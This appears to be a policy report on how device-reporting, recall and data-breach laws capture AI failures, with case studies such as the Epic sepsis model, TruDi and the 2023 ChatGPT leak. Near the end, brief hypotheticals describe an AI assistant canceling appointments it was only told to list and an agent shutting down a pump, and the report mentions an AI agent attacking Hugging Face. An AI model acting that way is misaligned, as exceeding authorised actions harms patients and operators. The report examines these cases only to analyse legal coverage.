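A manufacturer has less discretion over whether to report a correction than it may appear, because the "risk to health" that makes a correction reportable includes cases where the probability of serious harm is remote. Under Part 803, a remote probability is generally a reason not to report a malfunction. A manufacturer could therefore be right not to report a series of misses by its software and still have to report the update that fixes them. But if it leaves the software unchanged, it has no correction to report.

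A company that decides not to report a correction or removal must record its reasons and have a designated person review them. eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* requires the company to keep this record for two years beyond the device's expected life and to show it to the FDA on request.

The FDA sometimes overrules the company's judgement. Devine, a consultant on device regulation, quotes an FDA letter to a company that had installed "interim mitigating software" on all 16 of a customer's units in August 2015. The agency, which heard nothing until November, classed the update as a recall and said the company should have reported it.

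A recall, in this sense, doesn't necessarily remove anything from a hospital. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* define it as the removal or correction of a product that the agency considers to be in violation of the law and against which it would take legal action. Under Part 7, the company almost always begins the recall, and the FDA then evaluates the hazard and assigns a class:

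- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.
- **Class II:** the harm may be temporary or reversible, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- **Class III:** the product is unlikely to cause any harm to health.

The missed-tumour update could be Class I or Class II, depending on how likely the FDA thinks a miss is to cause serious harm. Part 806 requires the company to report a recall in either class, but only to keep a record of a Class III recall. The FDA lists recalls in a weekly public report, and the company writes to its customers with instructions. Whether a hospital rechecks the scans that the old version read may depend on those instructions.

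Under Part 810, the FDA can act against a company that refuses to recall a dangerous device. It must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death, and give the company a chance to consult. It can then order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals to stop using it. The company can ask for a hearing, after which the FDA may extend the order to a full recall. The agency rarely uses this power, but the possibility presumably makes companies more willing to start recalls themselves.

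### Clinical software that isn't a device

All these duties apply only if the software is a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software from that category if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reviews. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information of the kind found in patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support the decisions of a health professional, not a patient. It must also let the professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software.

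Software that reads chest scans fails the first condition, so it remains a device. Drug interaction warnings and tools that match patients to treatment guidelines typically qualify for the exclusion, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers. If an excluded tool gives dangerous advice, Part 803 doesn't require its developer or the hospital to report the failure, even if the patient dies.

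The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance explains how the agency applies the four conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions Congress had not. The agency issued a softer version on January 6, 2026. Chen's *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide* (2026) dates a further revision to January 29.

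The main change concerns software that gives a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now intends to "exercise enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* points out that this software may still legally be a device. Because the agency doesn't plan to enforce the device rules against it, its developer is unlikely to file failure reports.

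The new text also drops a discussion of urgent decisions and of automation bias, which means accepting a computer's answer without checking it. JD Supra concludes that more software can now avoid device status. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* disagrees about urgent decisions, because software for time-critical situations is still a device in several of the FDA's examples. Hardian Health has the better argument for sepsis and stroke alerts, which the CITI Program lists among the FDA's examples of devices. The guidance isn't binding, though, and the developer of a borderline product is the first to decide whether it is a device.

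### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which the FDA had not reviewed.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, but only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

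The researchers also calculated a 0.63 probability that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Chance would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital before testing it.

Failure reports would probably not have revealed this even if Part 803 had clearly applied. When the model missed a case, it gave no alert, and a doctor who diagnosed sepsis without one had little reason to think of the software. The study included every patient, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem, so it could measure how often the model failed.

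The version that Wong and colleagues tested is now out of date. In September 2022 the FDA's guidance listed sepsis alerts as devices. The following month, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it with patients. In April 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis.

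### Late reports and hidden reports

Manufacturers don't always report on time. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined reports that reached MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, there were more than 4.4 million reports, of which 13,587 involved deaths, 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions. Manufacturers sent 13.6% of the reports late, and over two-thirds of these came more than six months after the company learned of the event.

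Nearly 30% of device adverse event reports were either late or had missing or invalid dates (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). For roughly 16%, nobody can tell from the database whether the company met the deadline, so the claim in some press coverage that a third were late isn't quite right.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*, so the FDA should be able to remove much of the delay by pursuing a few companies. But the study covers only events that manufacturers eventually reported, so it can't show how many they wrongly decided not to report. An accompanying editorial, quoted in the BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), calls for active surveillance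 using data from routine care, which is similar to how the Michigan sepsis study worked.

For about two decades the FDA kept a large share of device reports out of public view. Part 803 lets the agency grant exemptions and alternative forms of reporting, and under its alternative summary reporting programme some manufacturers sent periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports. The summaries went into an internal database rather than the public MAUDE database. Summary reporting saved the companies and the agency work on events they thought they already understood.

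Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019) that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. In 2016, the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the internal database received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public record before choosing a stapler would have been badly misled, even though the manufacturers had reported in a way the FDA allowed.

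The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published records of about 5.7 million incidents. A newer scheme, begun in August 2018, lets eligible manufacturers report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries. These summaries do appear in MAUDE, but one entry can represent many events, so anyone who counts entries will undercount malfunctions.

### How the European Union compares

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also leaves the first judgement to the manufacturer, but its deadlines are shorter. A manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority, 10 if it involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 if it involves a serious threat to public health. An incident counts as serious if it directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to one of these outcomes. The regulation requires governments to encourage reports from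 health professionals and patients, and some countries make reporting compulsory for professionals.

One European rule suits AI better than anything in Part 803. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious individually, if the increase could significantly change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. They must also specify in advance how they will detect such an increase. For software that misses some tumours even when it works as intended, the rule focuses on the rate of misses rather than on any single miss, although the manufacturer still has to learn of the misses.

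The public can see less in the EU than in the United States. The regulation requires EUDAMED, the EU's device database, to publish field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about a correction or recall. For incident reports, it requires only an "appropriate" level of public access, not a searchable file of individual reports like MAUDE. The first four parts of EUDAMED, which became compulsory in May 2026, cover companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, but not incident reports. Until the incident part is in use, manufacturers report incidents through national systems, and people must look for safety notices on the websites of national authorities.

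## What medical device reports and recalls show about AI

US device law has produced well over a thousand public reports about medical devices that use AI, but in many of them the AI had no known part in the problem. Neither MAUDE nor the FDA's recall database has a marker for AI, so researchers start from a list that the FDA compiles by searching its authorisation documents for AI-related terms. The list had 1,357 products by late 2025, according to Reuters. It is incomplete, as the FDA warns, and it includes whole scanners in which AI does only one of many jobs. Any problem with a listed device, such as a cracked handle, therefore counts as a problem with an AI device.

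### What the reports contain

Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, read 429 MAUDE reports on listed devices to judge whether AI could have contributed to the reported problem. They thought it possible in about a quarter of the reports and found too little detail to judge in about a third, so AI was a possible factor in nearly four in ten of the reports they could assess. Reuters ran a cruder keyword search of at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 and found at least 115 (8%) that mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A keyword search misses any report that describes a wrong result without naming a cause.

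*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 63% of the reports: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes (319) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275). The paper's text attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices. This seems inconsistent with its own table, in which the four product types with the most reports account for 776, or 82%. By either figure, the reports are highly concentrated, but it is less clear that they are more concentrated than reports on devices without AI, for which the paper gives 85%.

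An average across these reports therefore mostly reflects a microbe identifier and a glucose meter. Many of the microbe identifier's errors seem to come from gaps in the library of known profiles it compares samples against. Babic and colleagues don't conclude that either product is bad, because nobody has published how often people use them and the two companies may be diligent about reporting problems. A remote patient-monitoring system called WAVE had only two reports, but both involved emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

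The reports on AI devices also have more gaps than device reports in general. None of the 943 gave the event's location. The date was missing from 32% (22% for all devices) and the reporter's occupation from 30% (13% for all devices). Companies can't always fill these gaps. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the customer refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

Counting reports by category can be misleading even when the reports are complete. The 943 MAUDE reports included two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but neither family's account linked the death to the device. In another case, a HeartFlow test wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. HeartFlow traced the mistake to an analyst, not the software, but the event stayed in the database as an injury. Babic and colleagues treat this as over-reporting. The company was probably right to report it,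 because Part 803 covers user error, but a researcher counting AI faults has to read the narrative to exclude it.

Many reported problems with AI medical devices come from the people and equipment around the AI. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an analysis of 266 safety events reported to MAUDE over six years. Of these, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. About 16% of the events harmed a patient, and mistakes in using the device were more common in that group. These figures may understate algorithm faults, because a blurred image is much easier to notice than a subtly wrong answer.

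### Faults that don't fit the form

A MAUDE report describes one event, usually with one patient. The form has no dedicated field for the AI model's version or for a change in the kind of patient a hospital treats, though a new version or a different mix of patients can make a device less accurate. Suppose a company develops a diabetes tool with data from obese younger men, and clinics then use it for older men who aren't obese. Statisticians call this covariate shift because the inputs have changed, even if the disease is equally common in both groups. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the disease changes. Either kind of change may make the tool gradually worse without any single event that a nurse would call a malfunction.

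Some errors can't be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient's outcome would prove it, because one in five people with an 80% risk should turn out to be healthy. Similarly, a skin cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it may raise more false alarms in paler patients. Someone would have to compare similar patients to notice this, and a doctor filing a report normally has only one in mind.

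A wrong reading by the software can also look like a doctor's error, as in the missed lung tumour, where the report carries the radiologist's name but may not include the software's output. Conversely, doctors can misread software that is working as designed, and many will if it expresses risk in log odds, a mathematical scale that few clinicians use. If a tool for sorting emergency patients is useless, doctors will probably ignore it. They have no reason to report a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the FDA hears about it.

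Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers file quarterly updates on important changes to the training data, the conditions of use and the device's performance, including for different groups. Like the European rule on rising incident rates, this would suit AI better than more event reports. But a manufacturer can measure performance only if hospitals tell it what patients turned out to have, and many hospitals don't collect that information in a usable form.

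In March 2026 the FDA launched AEMS, which was due to replace the MAUDE database by the end of May and publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published in August, still used the old database, so the change may have been delayed. The FDA has not announced any changes to the questions on the report form. Faster publication will help people spot clusters of similar events, but it won't show which version of a model was running.

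### What the recalls add

Recall records are more likely than event reports to include a cause, because a company has to identify a fault to correct it. Four studies have matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall database. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked at timing, clinical testing and the type of company. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared root causes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence that companies published before and after authorisation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues,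 2026) modelled the time from authorisation to recall.

| Study | AI devices | Latest authorisations covered | Devices recalled | Recalls counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | March 2024 | Not given | 162 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | July 2023 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | Not given |

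These findings suggest that companies have recalled about one in twenty AI devices. The number of recalls is less certain because it depends on the counting method. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a device with a recall number, so one fault shared by five devices could count five times. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" their numbers.

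Many of the recalls had little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues attribute 75% of recalls to software, but their list also includes a cracked probe handle, a weak battery, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls. Some of the software faults were serious but not obviously AI faults. For example, one program could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans, which an ordinary programming error could easily cause.

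Chen and colleagues found that software design was the root cause of 42% of AI device recalls, compared with 7% of all recalls of devices the FDA cleared through its 510(k) route. Under 510(k), a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The figure was 32% for other software devices, which are a fairer comparison. But the researchers assembled that group partly by searching the recall records, including the cause field, for the word "software", which raises that figure.

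The categories are also too broad to help a developer much. "Software design" can cover a badly trained model, a faulty menu or a wrong unit of measurement. In 23% of the AI recalls the cause was still "under investigation by firm", compared with 9% of all 510(k) recalls. AI faults may be harder to trace, or the AI recalls may have been more recent.

Lee and colleagues found that 43% of AI device recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the figure for all 510(k) devices. That is a share of recalls, and about 97% of the AI devices got through their first year without one. The comparison also overstates the difference because so many AI devices are new. If the FDA cleared a device in early 2024, any recall the researchers found when they searched the records that November had to be an early one. A fair test would follow AI devices and other devices for the same length of time.

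MAUDE gave the public little warning of these recalls. No matching adverse event report was found for 26 of the 40 recalled devices in Lin and colleagues' data, or for 29 of the 43 in Ren and colleagues' data. The two teams matched records in different ways, which makes the shared result more credible, although both may have missed some reports. Companies probably found many of the faults through their own testing or complaints that didn't meet the reporting trigger. If so, some failures come to light only because companies must report corrections as well as adverse events.

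### Whether thin evidence predicts a recall

Most AI devices reach the US market without a trial on patients. Lee and colleagues calculated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of testing was among the most important drivers of recalls.

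Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the raw figures. Companies recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose documents were unclear. The difference shrank once the researchers allowed for other features of the devices. Where information about a study was missing, a recall was an estimated 39% more likely at any given time (hazard ratio 1.39, 95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52), though the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to more than triple the risk. The researchers still treat this as an association because their threshold was an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

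Hardware was a much better predictor of recalls. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference. If makers of scanners are less likely to run clinical studies than makers of diagnostic software, some of the risk that they attribute to missing validation may come from the hardware.

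Ren and colleagues may have the opposite problem, because their model also adjusts for problems already reported in MAUDE or in European safety notices. If poor testing leads to faults, and the faults lead first to reports and then to a recall, adjusting for the reports removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. Better testing before authorisation probably prevents some recalls, but 43 recalled devices are too few to estimate how many when there are more than 30 possible factors.

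### Why listed companies have more recalls

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls, or about ten times as many recalls per device as other companies. After the same kind of adjustment as before, their devices had 5.9 times the odds of being recalled at least once (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly, and they call for further study.

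They also found that 78% of the recalled devices from established listed companies and 97% of those from smaller listed companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 40% of those from private companies. These figures cover only recalled devices, so although they are consistent with the idea of rushed launches, they can't show how often listed companies skip testing in general.

Sales are a simpler explanation. Listed companies accounted for nearly 99% of the recalled units, so at least their recalled products were very widely used. A fault that appears once in 100,000 scans will probably be found if thousands of hospitals use the product, but may never appear if only ten do. Large listed companies also make many of the scanners and other machines, which can fail in more ways than software alone. The study's model did not include sales or hardware.

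Listed companies may also be more willing to report faults, because they tend to have bigger compliance departments and more to lose if regulators or shareholders discover a concealed one. A start-up may instead quietly fix a fault in an update and call it an improvement. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't count software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. If willingness to report were the main reason for listed companies' extra recalls, those recalls should be mostly minor and concern faults that the companies found themselves. If the devices were worse, serious recalls would be more frequent for the same amount of use. The published study doesn't include the figures needed to test either explanation, so a hospital would be unwise to choose a private supplier based on its findings.

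### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021 its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. According to the company, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Medical device reports about TruDi rose from about 3 a year before the change (eight in roughly three years) to about 25 a year since (at least 100 in about four years).

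At least 10 of the later reports involved injuries, and most of those alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Reuters describes a puncture at the base of one patient's skull and a leak of cerebrospinal fluid from another's nose. Two more patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both sued. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the supporting material confidential.

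Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link to the system or its AI. Acclarent denies the claims and argues in court that it distributed TruDi but didn't design or manufacture it. FDA records don't make clear who did. The July 2023 letter clearing version 3 (FDA, 2023) is addressed to Acclarent, care of a regulatory manager at Biosense Webster in Israel. The manufacturer's identity matters for disclosure as well as liability, because the manufacturer has the main duty to report.

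Integra is right about the limits of the reports. Surgeons may have used TruDi far more often after 2021, and nobody has published the number of operations. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of the same incident. Publicity or a recall letter asking customers to report problems can also prompt people to report events they would previously have left unreported.

TruDi's instruments could also produce the same kind of error without any AI. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0825-2020*, a copy of an FDA entry, describes a March 2019 recall of suction instruments whose calibration made the system display the tip wrongly. This was long before TruDi had AI. In November 2021, a month after the AI announcement, Acclarent recalled another 1,543 wrongly calibrated suction instruments, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing*. One listed risk was damage to the carotid artery. RecallCheck's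 *FDA Device Recall #Z-2507-2024* covers 265 more in July 2024. Some of the later reports could be about the instruments recalled in 2021, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison especially unreliable.

However, the software was at fault at least once. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units running version 2.3.1, which displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The agency lists the cause as "Software Design Change". Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the affected systems until they had installed version 2.3.2. The entry doesn't mention AI, so a reader can't tell whether the change involved the machine-learning code.

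To find out whether the AI made TruDi more dangerous, investigators would need the number of operations with each software version, and logs showing which features were on and how accurately staff had calibrated the instruments. They could then compare error rates for the same instruments under the old and new software. The companies and hospitals probably have much of this information. The rise in reports is a good reason for the FDA to ask for it, but it isn't enough evidence to blame the algorithm.

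### What came out because reporting was compulsory

Without the device reports, the public would probably know of TruDi's alleged failures only from the two lawsuits. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* covers only Ralph's operation and relies on Reuters and court records. Reuters could describe a wider pattern because the FDA had been collecting device reports since before the AI existed.

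Compulsory reporting also reveals failures that hurt nobody, which rarely make the news. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and none mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters it had reviewed all 16 and found that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed but declined to explain each case fully. The public can't check this account, but Medtronic might never have had to give one without the reports.

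Doctors and patients can also report device problems to the FDA voluntarily. In June 2025 someone reported that Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound images, was labelling body parts incorrectly. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue. FDA staff have to work out who is right, and there are now fewer of them to do it. Former employees told Reuters that a unit that assessed AI devices lost around 15 of its roughly 40 scientists in early 2025. The health department says that its standards haven't changed and that it is still recruiting.

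The table sets event reports and recall entries against the five tests of usable failure data.

| Test | MAUDE reports | Recall entries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Yes, but the company judges harm and malfunction | Yes, but the company judges the risk to health |
| Event-level record | Mostly, apart from summary reports | One entry per correction, not per failure |
| AI identified | Only by matching with the FDA's list | Only by matching, though some entries give the software version |
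| Cause described | Often missing or unclear | Usually a broad category |
| Exposure known | No | Units affected, but not how often people used them |

Adding the software version and whether an AI function was in use at the time to the report form would fix the weakest point with little extra work. Use is harder to count for a home glucose meter than for software that reads hospital scans, because many hospital systems already log every scan they process. Manufacturers could report the number of scans each quarter without identifying patients.

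## Data breach laws and the company's own judgement of harm

Medical device reports are triggered by harm to a patient or a malfunction that could cause it. A data breach notice instead follows when personal information reaches someone who has no right to it, often before anyone knows whether harm will result. Breach laws apply to almost every kind of business, so they reach far more organisations than device law. But they cover an AI failure only if it exposes personal data or, in some places, destroys or alters it.

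### How notification became compulsory

In April 2002 an intruder broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, and the state took weeks to tell them. Few laws at the time required organisations to disclose a breach, so a company that lost its customers' data could usually decide whether to tell them, and most had good commercial reasons not to.

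California's legislature responded with SB 1386, which took effect on July 1, 2003. It required businesses and state agencies to notify residents if an unauthorised person had acquired, or probably had acquired, certain unencrypted data about them. The law originally covered a name together with a social security number, a driver's licence number, or a financial account number with its password or code. The legislature has since added medical, biometric and other data.

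The law's effect outside California became clear in 2005. Criminals posing as legitimate customers had bought personal records from ChoicePoint, a data broker. The company at first notified only Californians, about 35,000 of them. After people elsewhere asked why they had heard nothing, it notified roughly 110,000 more. Other states copied the law, and by 2018 all fifty had one.

### Who judges the risk

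The main rules differ in what triggers a notice and in how much the breached organisation has to decide for itself.

| Rule | Trigger | Who hears | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Someone unauthorised acquired listed data, or probably did | The people affected, and the attorney general above 500 residents | 30 days for the people affected |
| Florida | Unauthorised access to listed data, unless the company finds financial harm unlikely | The people affected, and the state from 500 residents | 30 days |
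| GDPR, Article 33 | Any personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to cause a high risk to people | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| US health privacy rules | Improper use or disclosure of health data, unless compromise is improbable | Patients and the health department, and the media above 500 people in one state | 60 days, but yearly to the department below 500 |
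| US securities rule | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | The public | Four business days after the company finds it material |

California's law has no risk-of-harm test, so a company must notify people even if it thinks the thief will do nothing with their data. The company still has to judge whether an intruder took anything, and incomplete logs may leave that uncertain. Florida's law does have a risk-of-harm test, but a company that uses it to avoid notifying people must investigate, consult the police, write down why it expects no identity theft or other financial harm, and send that document to the state within 30 days. Florida's officials therefore learn of some decisions not to notify, which is unusual.

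The US health privacy rules under a law called HIPAA show how much the wording of such a test can matter. The first version, in 2009, required notice only if a breach posed a significant risk of harm. The US health department decided that organisations could read this too generously, so it changed the test in 2013. An improper disclosure now counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The organisation has to consider how sensitive the information was, who received it, whether anyone viewed it, and how far the risk has been reduced.

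The department publishes every health breach that affects 500 people or more, with the organisation's name, the number of people affected and a general category such as theft or hacking. The number can change greatly after the first report. Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, first gave a placeholder figure of 500 for its 2024 breach, and the total eventually reached about 193 million.

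The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires a company to report a breach to the supervisory authority unless the company concludes that a risk to people is unlikely. The company must document every breach, reported or not, so that the authority can check its reasoning. In 2020, Ireland's authority fined Twitter €450,000 for late reporting and poor documentation of a bug that had made some users' protected posts public. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, which would give companies more discretion.

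The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the securities rule in 2023 to protect investors. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, so a leak that is disastrous for a few hundred people may be immaterial to a company worth a trillion dollars. The four-day deadline for disclosure starts when the company itself decides that an incident is material. It must decide "without unreasonable delay", but an outsider can rarely tell whether it did.

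In all these regimes, the breached organisation makes the first judgement because it alone has the facts, and it can abuse that position. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers, including about 600,000 US driver's licence numbers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 under a programme meant for researchers who report bugs, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. A new chief executive disclosed the breach to the public a year later. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. The threat of prosecution deters deliberate cover-ups, but it does much less to stop a company from being too optimistic when it judges whether a breach is "unlikely to result in a risk".

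### The US rule for critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The act followed concern over major attacks such as those on the software company SolarWinds and the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The government had relied on voluntary reports from victims. The act will require operators in sectors such as energy, water and health care to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24.

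The duty is not yet in force. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. In 2024, CISA expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organisations, but many commenters wanted a narrower scope, and it may well have changed since then.

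The 72 hours will begin when an organisation reasonably believes that a qualifying incident has occurred, so here too the victim makes the first judgement. Congress exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests and barred their use as evidence in lawsuits. These protections should make companies more candid, but people outside government will learn only what CISA chooses to pass on.

CIRCIA may not cover many AI failures either. Federal law defines an incident as an event that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority". If a utility authorises an AI agent to adjust its equipment and the agent shuts down a pump by mistake, the utility could reasonably argue that nobody acted without authority.

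### Which AI failures count as breaches

An AI assistant that answers patients' messages for a clinic might send a woman's test results to another patient with a similar name. In the United States this would presumably be a breach under the health privacy rules, and in Europe it would be one under the GDPR. The clinic might have to tell the woman, and the software's mistake would not excuse it.

If an AI assistant tells a man to take twice the safe dose of his medicine, data breach laws don't require the company to report it, even if he dies, because no personal data was lost or exposed. Medical device reporting rules may apply if the assistant counts as a device, but they don't cover many such tools.

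Suppose a clinic's AI assistant cancels forty appointments that it was only supposed to list. US breach laws would not normally cover this. The European definition is broader because it includes the accidental loss or alteration of personal data through a breach of security. The clinic would still have to decide whether an authorised assistant exceeding its instructions counts as a breach of security. If it restored the appointments from a backup within minutes, it could also conclude that the risk to patients was too small to report.

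The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so a developer may be breaking the law if its chatbot invents a criminal record for someone. But inaccuracy isn't a breach of security, so the developer has no duty to notify anyone. Breach law would not have helped Angela Lipps either, because the facial recognition match that led to her arrest didn't expose anyone's data to an outsider.

When an AI agent attacks a company, as happened to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the duty to notify generally falls on the company whose data the agent took rather than on the agent's developer, which may know much more about why the agent attacked.

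### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat histories. OpenAI took the service offline. Four days later it published an explanation, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, which described a fault in the ordinary software around the model.

ChatGPT kept copies of user information in a fast memory store called Redis to avoid querying its main database for every request. Its servers shared a pool of connections to that store. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply could stay in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually produced an error, but if the leftover reply was of the expected type, the user saw someone else's data. The bug was in an open-source library, and a change OpenAI made that morning sharply increased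 the number of cancelled requests.

OpenAI then found that the same bug might have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email addresses, payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards.

The language model had worked normally, so this was a failure of an AI product rather than of the AI itself, like the cracked probe handles among the recalls of AI devices. It is still a useful test of the breach laws because the facts are well known. California's law probably didn't require notice, because the last four digits of a card aren't an account number and chat titles aren't on the list of protected data, however revealing they are. The health privacy rules don't normally cover a consumer chatbot, and OpenAI had no public shareholders to inform. That left the GDPR,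 which treats names and email addresses as personal data, so the only question was the risk to the people concerned.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the leak from the press. According to its eventual decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority opened an inquiry on its own initiative. On March 30, 2023, ten days after the leak, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The inquiry quickly expanded to cover the legal basis for training the model, the lack of age checks and the inaccuracy of some of ChatGPT's answers. The Garante lifted the ban that April on condition that OpenAI made specified changes.

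In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. One of the five alleged violations was failure to notify the Garante of the leak. OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome's court of first instance, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, almost exactly three years after the leak, the court annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

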